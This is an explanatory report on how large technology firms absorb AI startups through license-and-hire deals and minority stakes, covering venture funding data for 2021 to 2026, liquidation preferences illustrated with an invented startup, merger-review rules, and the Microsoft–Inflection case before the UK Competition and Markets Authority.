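# Large technology firms' acquisitions of AI startups, venture funding and competition policy

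## How startups are funded and sold, and when a sale is reviewed

Large technology firms have bought young companies for decades, some for their products and some for their engineers. Since 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have absorbed the teams and technology of several artificial intelligence (AI) startups, often without buying the company. In some cases the large firm took a minority stake, and in others it paid to license the startup's technology and hired the people who had built it. Competition authorities, which review mergers, have had to consider whether these arrangements count as mergers.

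One common explanation for these deals is that AI models cost so much to develop that startups run short of money and turn to firms that can cover the cost. In *No Exit*, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) argue instead that the buyers chose unusual deal forms to avoid merger review, and that the best-known startups involved were not about to fail. To compare the two explanations, readers need to know how startups raise money, who receives what when one is sold, and which deals come before a competition authority.

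### Three rounds and a shrinking bank balance

A company with no revenue can rarely borrow, because a bank wants regular interest payments. It sells shares instead, usually to venture capital funds, which specialise in young private companies. Fund managers expect many of their investments to fail and hope that one or two will make enough to cover those losses many times over.

Brindle is an invented company that two researchers set up to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In its first round, the seed round, investors pay $6 million for a fifth of the shares. That price implies a valuation of $30 million for the whole company, including the new cash, though nobody has offered to buy it for that sum. In its Series A round, once it has a working model, Brindle sells another fifth for $24 million, at a valuation of $120 million. In its Series B, it sells a further fifth for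 $70 million, at a valuation of $350 million. Brindle has now raised $100 million. Each round creates new shares, which reduces the existing shareholders' portions, so the founders and employees now hold 51.2 per cent.

Brindle's rounds are large for a software company but small for a developer of AI models. Carta, which keeps share registers for startups, publishes medians from its clients' rounds. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) reports a median seed round of $4.1 million at a valuation of $24.3 million, a Series A of $14.4 million at $80 million, and a Series B of $25 million at $191 million. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports a median Series A valuation of about $300 million for developers of general-purpose models, compared with $55 million for companies outside AI.

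Investors pay in stages so that they can refuse the next round to a company that disappoints. A startup therefore watches its runway, the number of months before its cash runs out. With $70 million in the bank and spending that exceeds revenue by $3.5 million a month, Brindle has a runway of 20 months, which is tight but normal. Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, cites 18 to 24 months between rounds as the standard advice, and found a median of 1.9 years between seed and Series A at the end of 2025. If Brindle commits $28 million to computing time for a bigger model, its runway drops to 12 months. Finding investors can take months, so the founders have to start looking for them almost at once.

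A model developer pays for computing long before it knows what the result will sell for, whereas an ordinary software company spends mostly on salaries and can reduce its spending by hiring less. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had a net loss of $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) attributes the loss to development costs, especially computing. Developers with much more revenue can also spend more than they earn. The research group Epoch AI, using press reports of company projections, estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training, on revenue of $4.5 billion.

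Training is also a continuing expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, which a developer has to keep funding as long as it wants to build better models. This spending does not reliably secure a lasting lead, because a competitor that learns from the leaders what works may be able to copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

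If Brindle's next investors value it at less than $350 million, it has a down round. The founders give up more of the company for each dollar raised, and employees who received shares or options at the old price may find them worth little. Down rounds made up 7.7 per cent of the financings in Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers deals the law firm handled. In another sign of caution, 11.1 per cent of deals had "pay-to-play" terms, which press existing investors to keep contributing in later rounds. That was the highest share since the series began in 2014. These figures leave out companies that looked for money and found none.

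### Four endings, and the investors' clock

As its cash runs low, Brindle can raise a new funding round, list on a stock exchange, sell itself or close. A new round only postpones the choice among the other three. A listing or a sale is called an exit, because it lets investors turn their shares into money. If Brindle closes, they usually get whatever is left after its creditors are paid.

A listing lets the founders keep control and gives the company traded shares it can use to buy other businesses. But founders and other large holders typically have to wait six months before selling, and the market for new listings nearly closes in bad years. According to Broughman and colleagues, listings made up less than 20 per cent of exits by US venture-backed companies in every year from 2001 to 2023, but in several of those years they produced more than 60 per cent of the money from exits. The few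 biggest successes therefore end in listings, and most other exits are sales.

The investors also have a deadline. Venture managers mostly invest money from institutions known as limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments. A fund traditionally lasts ten years, and Walker (2026), in *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital*, notes that managers can typically extend it to twelve. The managers usually keep 20 per cent of the profits and charge a yearly fee of about 2 per cent, and they need to show returns before they can raise another fund. If Brindle's seed investor bought in during year four of its fund, that fund may be in year nine when the Series B money runs low. The Series B investor may sit on the same board, but its fund is newer, so it can wait longer.

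This pressure has been building across the industry. PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026) puts the cumulative cash flow to limited partners since 2022 at roughly minus $200 billion, and attributes this to a shortage of large exits. Some startups relieve the pressure without an exit by letting employees sell shares while the company stays private, and some managers move their holdings into a "continuation fund" with a later end date.

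A short runway also weakens Brindle's bargaining position. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party gets if talks fail. If Brindle's outside option is to close in three months, a buyer who knows this needs to offer only a little more than Brindle would get by closing, unless there is a second bidder or a willing investor.

### Who gets what from a $120 million sale

Suppose Brindle fails to raise a Series C and accepts an offer of $120 million. Its investors would receive $100 million, although their 48.8 per cent stake would bring them only $58.6 million if the proceeds were divided by ownership. They would receive more because venture investors hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, a right to a set amount from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* lists the order of payment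 as wages and debts first, then preferred shareholders, then common shareholders, who are mainly founders and employees.

Brindle has no debts, and its investors have the usual terms. Their preference is "1x", meaning the amount they put in, and "non-participating", meaning that each investor must either take the preference or convert to common shares and take a proportional share of the proceeds. Cooley found a 1x preference in 97.5 per cent of its deals and non-participating shares in 98.1 per cent. At a sale price of $120 million, no investor would convert. The Series B investors, for example, would get about $25 million by converting and $70 million by taking their preference. After all the preferences are paid, $20 million is left for the common shares. If the founders own three-quarters of those, they receive $15 million and the employees $5 million, an average of $100,000 each for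 a staff of fifty.

| Sale price and terms | Investors | Founders | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million, 1x non-participating | $100.0m | $15.0m | $5.0m |
| $120 million, no preference | $58.6m | $46.1m | $15.4m |
| $120 million, 1x participating (preference plus a share of the rest) | $109.8m | $7.7m | $2.6m |
| $120 million, 2x non-participating | $120.0m | nothing | nothing |
| $500 million, 1x non-participating (all investors convert) | $244.0m | $192.0m | $64.0m |

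The preference also gives investors and founders different interests in the sale price. Above $100 million, every extra dollar goes to founders and employees until the price reaches $124 million, when the seed investors would begin to gain by converting. An investor whose fund is near its end therefore loses nothing by accepting a quick $105 million instead of holding out for $120 million. For the founders and employees, holding out would quadruple the payout, from $5 million to $20 million. Startup Company Lawyer's *Why do preferred stockholders have odd economic incentives upon a sale* (2008) shows the same effect with a simpler company.

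A buyer that needs the founders can avoid the liquidation preference by paying them as employees. Broughman and colleagues describe two pools of cash in the traditional acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. One pool goes to the shareholders, and the engineers earn the other by staying with the new employer. The preference doesn't apply to the second pool, so the headline price can be a poor guide to what the founders gained.

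### What passes to the buyer

In a full purchase, the buyer acquires all of Brindle's shares and, with them, its models, code, staff, customer contracts, debts and lawsuits. The old shareholders receive cash or shares in the buyer, and no independent company remains. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* notes that if the deal is an acqui-hire, the buyer often winds the startup down soon afterwards. Startups traditionally turned to acqui-hires when they had failed to raise another round and were close to liquidation, so this form best fits the explanation that startups sell because money is scarce.

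A large firm that takes a minority stake buys less than half of the startup's shares. Brindle keeps its staff, its technology and formal control over its decisions. Cash paid into the company lets it operate for longer before it needs more funding, while cash paid to existing shareholders lets them sell part of their holding. The investor gets a claim on future gains and sometimes a board seat, which gives it private information about the technology and any rival bids. The stake often comes with a commercial contract, such as an agreement that the startup will use the investor's cloud computers. A startup that depends on one firm for both cash and computing may have less freedom than the size of the stake suggests.

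A license-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, does not change who owns the startup. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* lists its usual parts: pay that encourages the team to stay with the new employer, a non-exclusive licence to the startup's intellectual property, and a promise by the startup not to sue over the poaching. Brindle would still own its models and could license them to others, and it would keep its customers, its debts and any employees the large firm did not want. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, says the large firm takes most of the startup's value without becoming its owner.

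The licence fee goes to the company, so shareholders receive money only if Brindle buys back their shares or pays a dividend. If Brindle received $120 million and passed $100 million to its investors, the remaining staff would be left in a company with $20 million, an ageing model and no founders. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, points out that investors, founders and employees can all profit from an ordinary exit, while in a deal like this the buyer and the founders choose who moves to the buyer. The equity of those left behind often becomes worthless, though terms vary and some deals have paid them.

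A single transaction can mix these forms. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, uses "reverse acquihire" for various combinations of hiring, licensing, investment and partnership, including deals in which the buyer takes a minority stake in a startup and hires its chief executive.

### When an authority looks at the deal

Merger control is the law that lets authorities review combinations of businesses and block or undo them. Many systems require the parties to report a deal before it closes if its value or the firms' turnover exceeds a notification threshold. Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act made such reporting compulsory in the United States in 1976, the agencies often learned of mergers only after completion, and courts then had to separate businesses that had already combined. That is hard to do once a buyer has merged Brindle's code into its own and split up the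 team.

After notification, the parties wait while the authority conducts an initial review. Most deals clear this stage. Broughman and colleagues calculate that US agencies demanded further information in about 3 per cent of eligible cases between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. If a deal does not clear this stage, the authority investigates whether it is likely to harm competition, and may accept remedies, such as the sale of part of the business, or try to stop the deal.

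This test is hard to apply to startups. Brindle's market share is tiny, so the case against its sale depends on what it might have become, and therefore on whether it could have kept funding its operations. Funding matters legally because, under the failing-firm defence, the parties argue that a merger does no harm if the target would have left the market anyway. If Brindle faced closure, its sale removes no future rival. The argument is much weaker if Brindle could have raised a Series C at half its old valuation, since a down round hurts shareholders but keeps the company in business as a competitor.

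Competition authorities never review some deals because they are too small. Brindle's $120 million sale would fall below the main US reporting threshold, which Shannon (2026) puts at roughly $134 million for 2026 in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*. Other deals may escape review because of their form. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* explains that US notification depends on the acquisition of stock or assets, and Haekens identifies a lasting change of control as the trigger in the European Union. A firm that hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence can argue that its deal meets neither test. Fridman disputes this for the United States, arguing that a team's know-how is itself an asset. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust*, by contrast, calls the concern about such deals misplaced.

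A merger below the notification thresholds can still be prohibited if it is harmful, and some authorities have the power to call in such deals for review. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes the license-and-hire form as lowering the risk of intervention without giving total immunity. The form may still protect firms considerably in practice, because an authority that wins a case after the deal has closed can order a firm to sell a subsidiary but would struggle to send a team of engineers back to their old employer.

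## How scarce venture funding has been for AI startups, 2021 to 2026

Venture money has been plentiful in total, although the idea that AI startups sell because they run out of money assumes it has been hard to raise. US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), a trade body that publishes quarterly figures with the data firm PitchBook. That was about 44 per cent more than in the whole of 2021, the previous record year, and AI companies raised 82.7 per cent of the 2026 amount. But a handful of companies raised most of the money, so the total is little evidence of whether any other startup could have found investors for its next round.

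### From the 2021 peak to the 2026 record

In 2021, low interest rates and plentiful cash raised startup valuations generally. Over the next two years, US venture funding fell by more than half. The table shows totals in billions of dollars from PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* for the second quarter (2026). The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Period | All US startups | AI startups | Other startups |
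|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 56.8 |

Between 2021 and 2023, venture funding fell by 42 per cent for AI companies and by 60 per cent for other startups. Funding rose by $49 billion in 2024, and $45 billion of that increase went to AI companies. In 2025, other startups still raised less than half of what they had raised in 2021.

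The best-known early license-and-hire deals date from 2024, when AI funding rose by almost two-thirds and nearly regained its 2021 level. A general shortage of money for AI therefore explains them poorly, although Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in March 2024, came soon after the low point in funding. The particular companies may still have struggled to raise money.

Quarterly totals fell steeply during 2026, from roughly $269 billion in the first quarter to $144 billion in the second and $98.4 billion in the third. Much of the drop depends on when a few very large rounds closed. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) reports that five US companies raised $188.6 billion in the first quarter, including $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Without those five companies, the first-quarter total would be about $80 billion, less than the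 third quarter's. The third-quarter total was still above the quarterly average for 2021.

Announced funding totals can also overstate how much of the money is new. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, but investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier.

### The money left for ordinary rounds

PitchBook and NVCA use the word "megadeal" for a round of $100 million or more. Smaller rounds raised about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Their share of the money fell from 43.8 per cent in 2024 to 33.1 per cent in 2025 and 12.5 per cent in the first half of 2026, as total funding grew quickly. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, smaller rounds will raise about as much in 2026 as they did in 2025.

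More startups are competing for the money, however. An estimated 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record of more than 10,000. These first rounds made up nearly three in five deals. AI has made it cheaper to start a software company, because coding tools speed up the work and founders can build on somebody else's model instead of training their own. Many of these companies will want a second round within a year or two, but the money available for rounds of that size has hardly grown since 2024.

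### Companies and funds that investors pass over

Many unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, have gone years without new funding. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* for the end of 2025 (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of US unicorns, around 350 companies, had not raised money since at least 2022. Some may be profitable and not need new investment, but others raised money at 2021 prices that nobody would pay now.

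*Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports PitchBook's figures from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a median discount of 59.1 per cent to the price of that round, so a share that cost $100 then would fetch about $41. The median discount is 54.1 per cent for companies that last raised in 2022 and zero for those that raised in 2026. Part of the discount arises because buyers have no recent price to go by and limited rights to information. Still, a company whose shares trade at such a discount would probably have to issue new ones far below its last price to raise more money, which makes selling the whole company more attractive.

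New venture funds have also struggled to raise money from their own investors. Only 81 first-time funds closed in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 460 in the whole of 2021, and they raised about 4.5 per cent of the money that went into US venture funds. NVCA found that funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1 per cent of the money, though they were only 6 per cent of the funds that closed. Three firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised nearly half of the total in the first half of the year. This matters to startups because newer managers often look for companies outside the networks where the large firms invest. Some of that activity has shifted away from the centre of the AI industry. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that New York overtook the Bay Area in closings of newer managers' funds for the first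 time in 20 years.

Record exits have not relieved the limited partners' shortage of cash. US venture-backed exits totaled $2.19 trillion in the first half of 2026, but SpaceX accounted for about $1.95 trillion of that through its listing and its purchase of xAI. SpaceX investors also cannot sell until lock-up periods end. In the third quarter, only 18 venture-backed companies listed, while 992 unicorns with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion remained private.

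Startups outside the favoured groups face the hardest market. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the *Venture Monitor*, which the bank sponsors, that investors have split between a few frontier AI companies and a broader set of young AI businesses. She finds that investors are selective about funding other startups, which raise less than at the 2021 peak. Unusually many of these startups' rounds have undisclosed terms, which often means a flat or down round, or special protection for the investors. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for a second straight quarter in the third quarter of 2026.

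Other sources of funding have narrowed too. Lenders made 280 recorded loans to venture-backed companies in the first half of 2026, against 1,119 in all of 2025. The loans still totalled $64.7 billion, but $20 billion of that was a refinancing for SpaceX. Hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, which often back companies shortly before a listing, have also become more selective. The rounds they joined in the first half were worth more than double those they joined in all of 2025, but the number of rounds fell to its lowest level since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA say this has hurt growth-stage companies that used to rely on such investors to fund them until an exit.

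### Second rounds for AI and other startups

A startup's second funding round is a better test of its access to funding than its first, which shows little about whether it can keep going. Among US companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1 per cent of the AI companies had raised another by the middle of 2026, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Carta found a median of 1.9 years between seed and Series A, so most of these companies had not yet had time to raise again, and both percentages will rise.

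The comparison favours AI companies, but some of the gap may reflect their need for money rather than their access to it. A company that spends heavily on computing has to return to investors sooner than one with a small payroll. Valuations are better evidence that investors prefer AI. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a Series A was valued at $83 million before the new money, against $44 million for other companies. At Series B, the figures were $267 million and $134 million. An AI startup that finds an investor therefore gives up a smaller stake for each dollar it raises.

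These medians cover only companies that raised a round. They don't measure the terms available to AI startups that investors turned down, which are the sort of company most likely to need a buyer.

### Why the deal counts disagree

Startups worldwide raised $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of deals fell by 18.1 per cent, according to CB Insights data reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026). Deals for AI companies fell by 21.4 per cent over the same period. In the third quarter alone, the total number of deals was 23.2 per cent lower than in the same quarter of 2025. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, October 2026) seems to combine the nine-month funding total with the third-quarter fall in deals in its headline.

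The decline in deals began earlier. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) shows that global funding rose 47 per cent in 2025 while the number of deals fell 17 per cent.

PitchBook and NVCA, which count only US-based companies, estimate that there were 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, a pace that would bring the year close to the 2021 record of 19,699. But they also count 3,258 AI deals and give these as 43.2 per cent of all deals, which implies only about 7,500 recorded deals. The other 2,100 or so appear to be an allowance for deals not yet discovered. At the recorded pace, 2026 would end slightly below 2025, so it is unclear whether the number of US deals is rising. The record for first financings depends on the same kind of estimate.

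Global totals vary as well. For the third quarter of 2026, International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives Crunchbase's total of $159 billion, Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's total of $170.9 billion, and CB Insights reported $187.2 billion. Crunchbase and CB Insights both found that funding fell from the second quarter, by 25 and 14.8 per cent respectively. Crunchbase put AI's share of the third-quarter total at 64 per cent. AI's 82.7 per cent share in the United States covers nine months, and subtracting the first half leaves roughly 70 per cent for the third quarter.

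### When a large firm's stake counts as venture funding

PitchBook and NVCA count any outside purchase of new equity in a startup as a venture deal, including direct investments by corporations. Data firms therefore record Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, as venture funding, although Meta hired the startup's chief executive as part of the deal. This is a problem for the test, because the venture total then includes a deal that some people explain by a lack of venture money.

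Funding rounds with at least one corporate investor came to $330.1 billion in the first half of 2026, and all other rounds came to about $83 billion. The $330.1 billion overstates what corporations invested, because it includes money that ordinary funds put into the same rounds. It also covers corporations of every kind, many of them outside the technology industry. Still, a high funding total is weak evidence that startups could have done without large technology firms if those firms supplied some of the money.

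The exit figures can miss license-and-hire deals. PitchBook and NVCA count an acquisition as an exit when a buyer takes most of a company's equity, so a startup can lose its founders and most of its staff to a large firm without appearing among the year's exits.

### The mood since October 2026

Investors have become more cautious about even the best-known AI startups. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early November, Tangermann (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that it had fallen short. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, put the reduced target at $20 billion and the valuation at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI was still trying to fill the round at the start of December.

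Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, attributes the weak demand to OpenAI's opaque finances and rapid spending. In September, OpenAI had told investors to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. At that rate, $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses, though operating losses can include non-cash costs.

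These difficulties are partly about price. PitchBook and NVCA listed OpenAI's valuation after its previous round as $852 billion, so even the reduced target of $1.25 trillion would be an increase of almost half. A company that cannot raise $20 billion at that valuation might well raise it at $900 billion, which would disappoint its shareholders but show that investors were still willing to fund it.

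Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls this a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. The offer price implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion, lower than investors had expected. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the listing.

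The caution extends to companies that build data centres for AI. Dominguez cites a 15 per cent yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the decision by Firmus, another builder, to withdraw its listing. AI shares had also fallen by the end of November, amid worries about spending and possible regulation. The venture totals stop at September, so they do not yet reflect any of this.

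### Frontier developers, model companies and application startups

Venture money was abundant for developers of the most advanced models until the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about $227 billion in the first nine months of that year, almost a third of global venture funding, according to CB Insights. They spend so much that they can still come under financial pressure within months if investors become less willing to fund them. But they can accept a lower valuation, go public or slow their spending before they need a buyer, and few buyers could afford them.

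Scarcity is harder to judge for mid-sized model companies, and has to be assessed company by company. Their computing bills call for rounds of $100 million or more, so smaller rounds are of little use to them. CB Insights counted 299 rounds of that size worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, across all industries. Some young model companies raised far more that quarter, including Safe Superintelligence with $5 billion and the French developer Mistral with $3.5 billion. Crunchbase counted a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more, up from 16 in the second quarter, and found that half of all the capital went to companies founded since 2022. Far less money was available in 2023 and early 2024. In both periods, a model company could raise a great deal if investors thought it might join the leaders, but had few options once they stopped thinking so.

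Small application startups, which build products on other companies' models, have found it easier than ever to raise a first round. They need less money, and AI tools let a few people do work that used to take a larger team. The second round is harder, because record numbers of these startups are competing for a pool of money that has stayed about the same size, and there are fewer new funds. Selling the company may then be their best option, but the buyer need not be a large technology firm. *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI startups had bought 195 other startups in 2026 by early October.

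## Microsoft and Inflection, 2024

In June 2023, Inflection AI, a Californian developer of language models, raised $1.3 billion. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and licensed its models, without buying the company. This was the first large license-and-hire deal in AI. The fullest account is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which removed the prices and many other details before publication.

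### A large round and a free chatbot

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who also sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection AI (2023) said that Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led a $1.3 billion funding round, which brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. Hu and Varghese of Reuters put the valuation at $4 billion in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. They report that the money was a mix of cash and cloud credit, so Inflection could spend part of it only on computing.

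Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, and expected it to rank near the top of the list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Competing at this level was expensive. *AI start-ups face a rough financial reality check* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Australian Financial Review, reports that Anthropic was then spending about $2 billion a year, on revenue of no more than $200 million.

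Inflection had almost no revenue. Its only established product was Pi, a free chatbot that it launched in May 2023 as a friendly companion, emphasising what the company called emotional intelligence. Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024) reports that Pi had 1 million daily and 6 million monthly users in early March 2024, whereas OpenAI had announced 100 million weekly users the previous November. Suleyman told Axios that Inflection's newest model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on the main measures and had been trained with 40 per cent as much computing power.

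Suleyman said that Pi's user numbers had been growing by around 10 per cent a week for two months, which would have more than doubled them. The CMA found that UK visits to Pi's site rose only slightly between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew materially. These figures cover only one country and exclude people who used Pi through its app, so they do not disprove his claim, but they suggest that Pi was not catching up.

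### Whether Inflection could have raised more

Inflection told its investors in a letter that it had chosen not to raise more money, calling further fundraising "not the best use of our investors' money", particularly in a "frothy" AI market, according to the Australian Financial Review. Investors pay high prices in a frothy market, so the letter implies that money was available. But Inflection was explaining an unusual deal to the people who had financed it, and it would have had reason to write much the same thing if it had tried and failed to raise money.

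Stability AI, which made image generators, is an example of a startup that was short of money at the time. Two former employees told the newspaper that it needed funds in late 2023 and struggled to persuade investors that businesses would buy its technology. It raised $50 million from Intel but remained under financial pressure, and later laid off staff. The reporting on Inflection's deal contains no similar account of a failed round. Inflection still had cash to distribute to investors when the deal closed, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

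To keep up with Google and OpenAI, Inflection would have to keep raising very large sums, and it had no revenue to show for the first $1.5 billion. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models because Pi had too few users. Microsoft had an interest in portraying Inflection as a weak competitor, but the usage figures support it on this point.

*Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been courting Suleyman for several months before the deal, and that Suleyman wanted to bring his staff. Nadella had made a similar offer to Sam Altman and his colleagues in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. OpenAI had plenty of investors, so Microsoft's interest in hiring a team does not depend on its employer being in financial trouble.

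Microsoft also knew unusually well how Inflection was doing. It had invested in both of Inflection's funding rounds and given it a line of credit, and Hoffman sat on both companies' boards. A startup may struggle to raise money elsewhere if its best-informed backer would rather hire its staff, though there is no direct evidence that this happened to Inflection.

### The parts of the deal

Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. The companies had been negotiating since at least 1 March, the date of a letter of intent that the CMA cites. Six days after that date, Axios published Suleyman's account of Pi's growth. The CMA lists five components of the deal. The prices in the table come from Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, which cites a person familiar with the deal.

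| Component | What it did | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved Suleyman, Simonyan and most of about 70 staff to Microsoft | Pay undisclosed |
| Non-exclusive licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property | $620 million |
| Waiver | Ended any claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the hiring | About $30 million |
| Larger line of credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer limits on its use | Undisclosed |
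| Transition services | Let former staff give Inflection technical help for a time | Undisclosed |

Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, which runs the Copilot chatbot and other consumer products, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft said it needed the licence so the new recruits could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Microsoft made the job offers conditional on the waiver, which removed a similar risk. It also obtained access to computing clusters, on terms the CMA redacted from its published text.

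Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it already had Copilot and did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. This is a reasonable commercial motive, but it does not fully explain the form of the deal, since a buyer that wants only the staff can still buy the company, as in a traditional acqui-hire. The Information reported that Microsoft did not want people to see the plan as an acquisition, and *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* notes that the structure may have been meant to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft may have had both motives, and the published part of the CMA's decision does not show which mattered more.

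### What the investors received

Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, citing The Information, reports that investors in Inflection's $225 million first round received 1.5 times their investment, and those in its $1.3 billion round received 1.1 times. Together, those returns would come to about $1.77 billion, roughly $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid.

Some of the difference came from Inflection's remaining cash. Investors also kept their shares in Inflection, which Silicon UK includes in the reported returns. Those returns therefore depend partly on an estimate of what Inflection was worth after losing most of its team. Nobody has published the split between cash and shares. Hu and Varghese report only that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay Greylock (Hoffman's venture firm), the investment firm Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what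 they had invested.

Even at face value, a return of 1.1 times the investment is poor for a venture fund. Microsoft's payment was about a sixth of Inflection's last valuation. If Inflection's investors had the usual 1x liquidation preference, a sale of the whole company for $650 million would have left its founders and employees with nothing for their common shares. Under the actual deal, those who moved to Microsoft could be compensated as employees there, in amounts that remain confidential.

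### What Inflection became

Inflection kept its name, its models and Pi. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling models to businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Bloomberg reports that Inflection, with far fewer staff, had more computing capacity than it needed and asked CoreWeave for a partial refund.

Pi continued on a smaller scale. In August 2024, Inflection announced that it would limit how many messages free users could send, to reduce the load on its chips. It also said it would let users export their conversations, making it easier to switch to another chatbot. Microsoft cited the announcement as evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future, but it could be read at least as easily as a sign that Inflection was giving up on the consumer market.

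### Why a team counted as an enterprise

The CMA opened its formal investigation in July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September. It could review the deal only if two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct, meaning that they had come under common ownership or control. Inflection was still independent, so the argument was about whether Microsoft had acquired a second enterprise.

UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so acquiring one does not require buying a company. The definition excludes "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a firm could find separately on the open market. Following a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring such assets separately, and whether the extra benefit came from the assets having already worked together at Inflection. It also looked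 for economic continuity, meaning that the acquired activity carries on under its new owner.

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to anyone. The recruits were working on Copilot, not Pi, so in Microsoft's view Inflection's business had not continued inside Microsoft.

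The CMA looked at the overall result instead of the individual contracts. Almost the whole team had moved, bringing established projects, priorities and ways of working that Microsoft could not have put together by hiring the same number of people who had not worked together. At Microsoft, the team continued to develop consumer AI products along the lines of Inflection's earlier plans, and it made no difference to the CMA's assessment whether those products were called Pi or Copilot.

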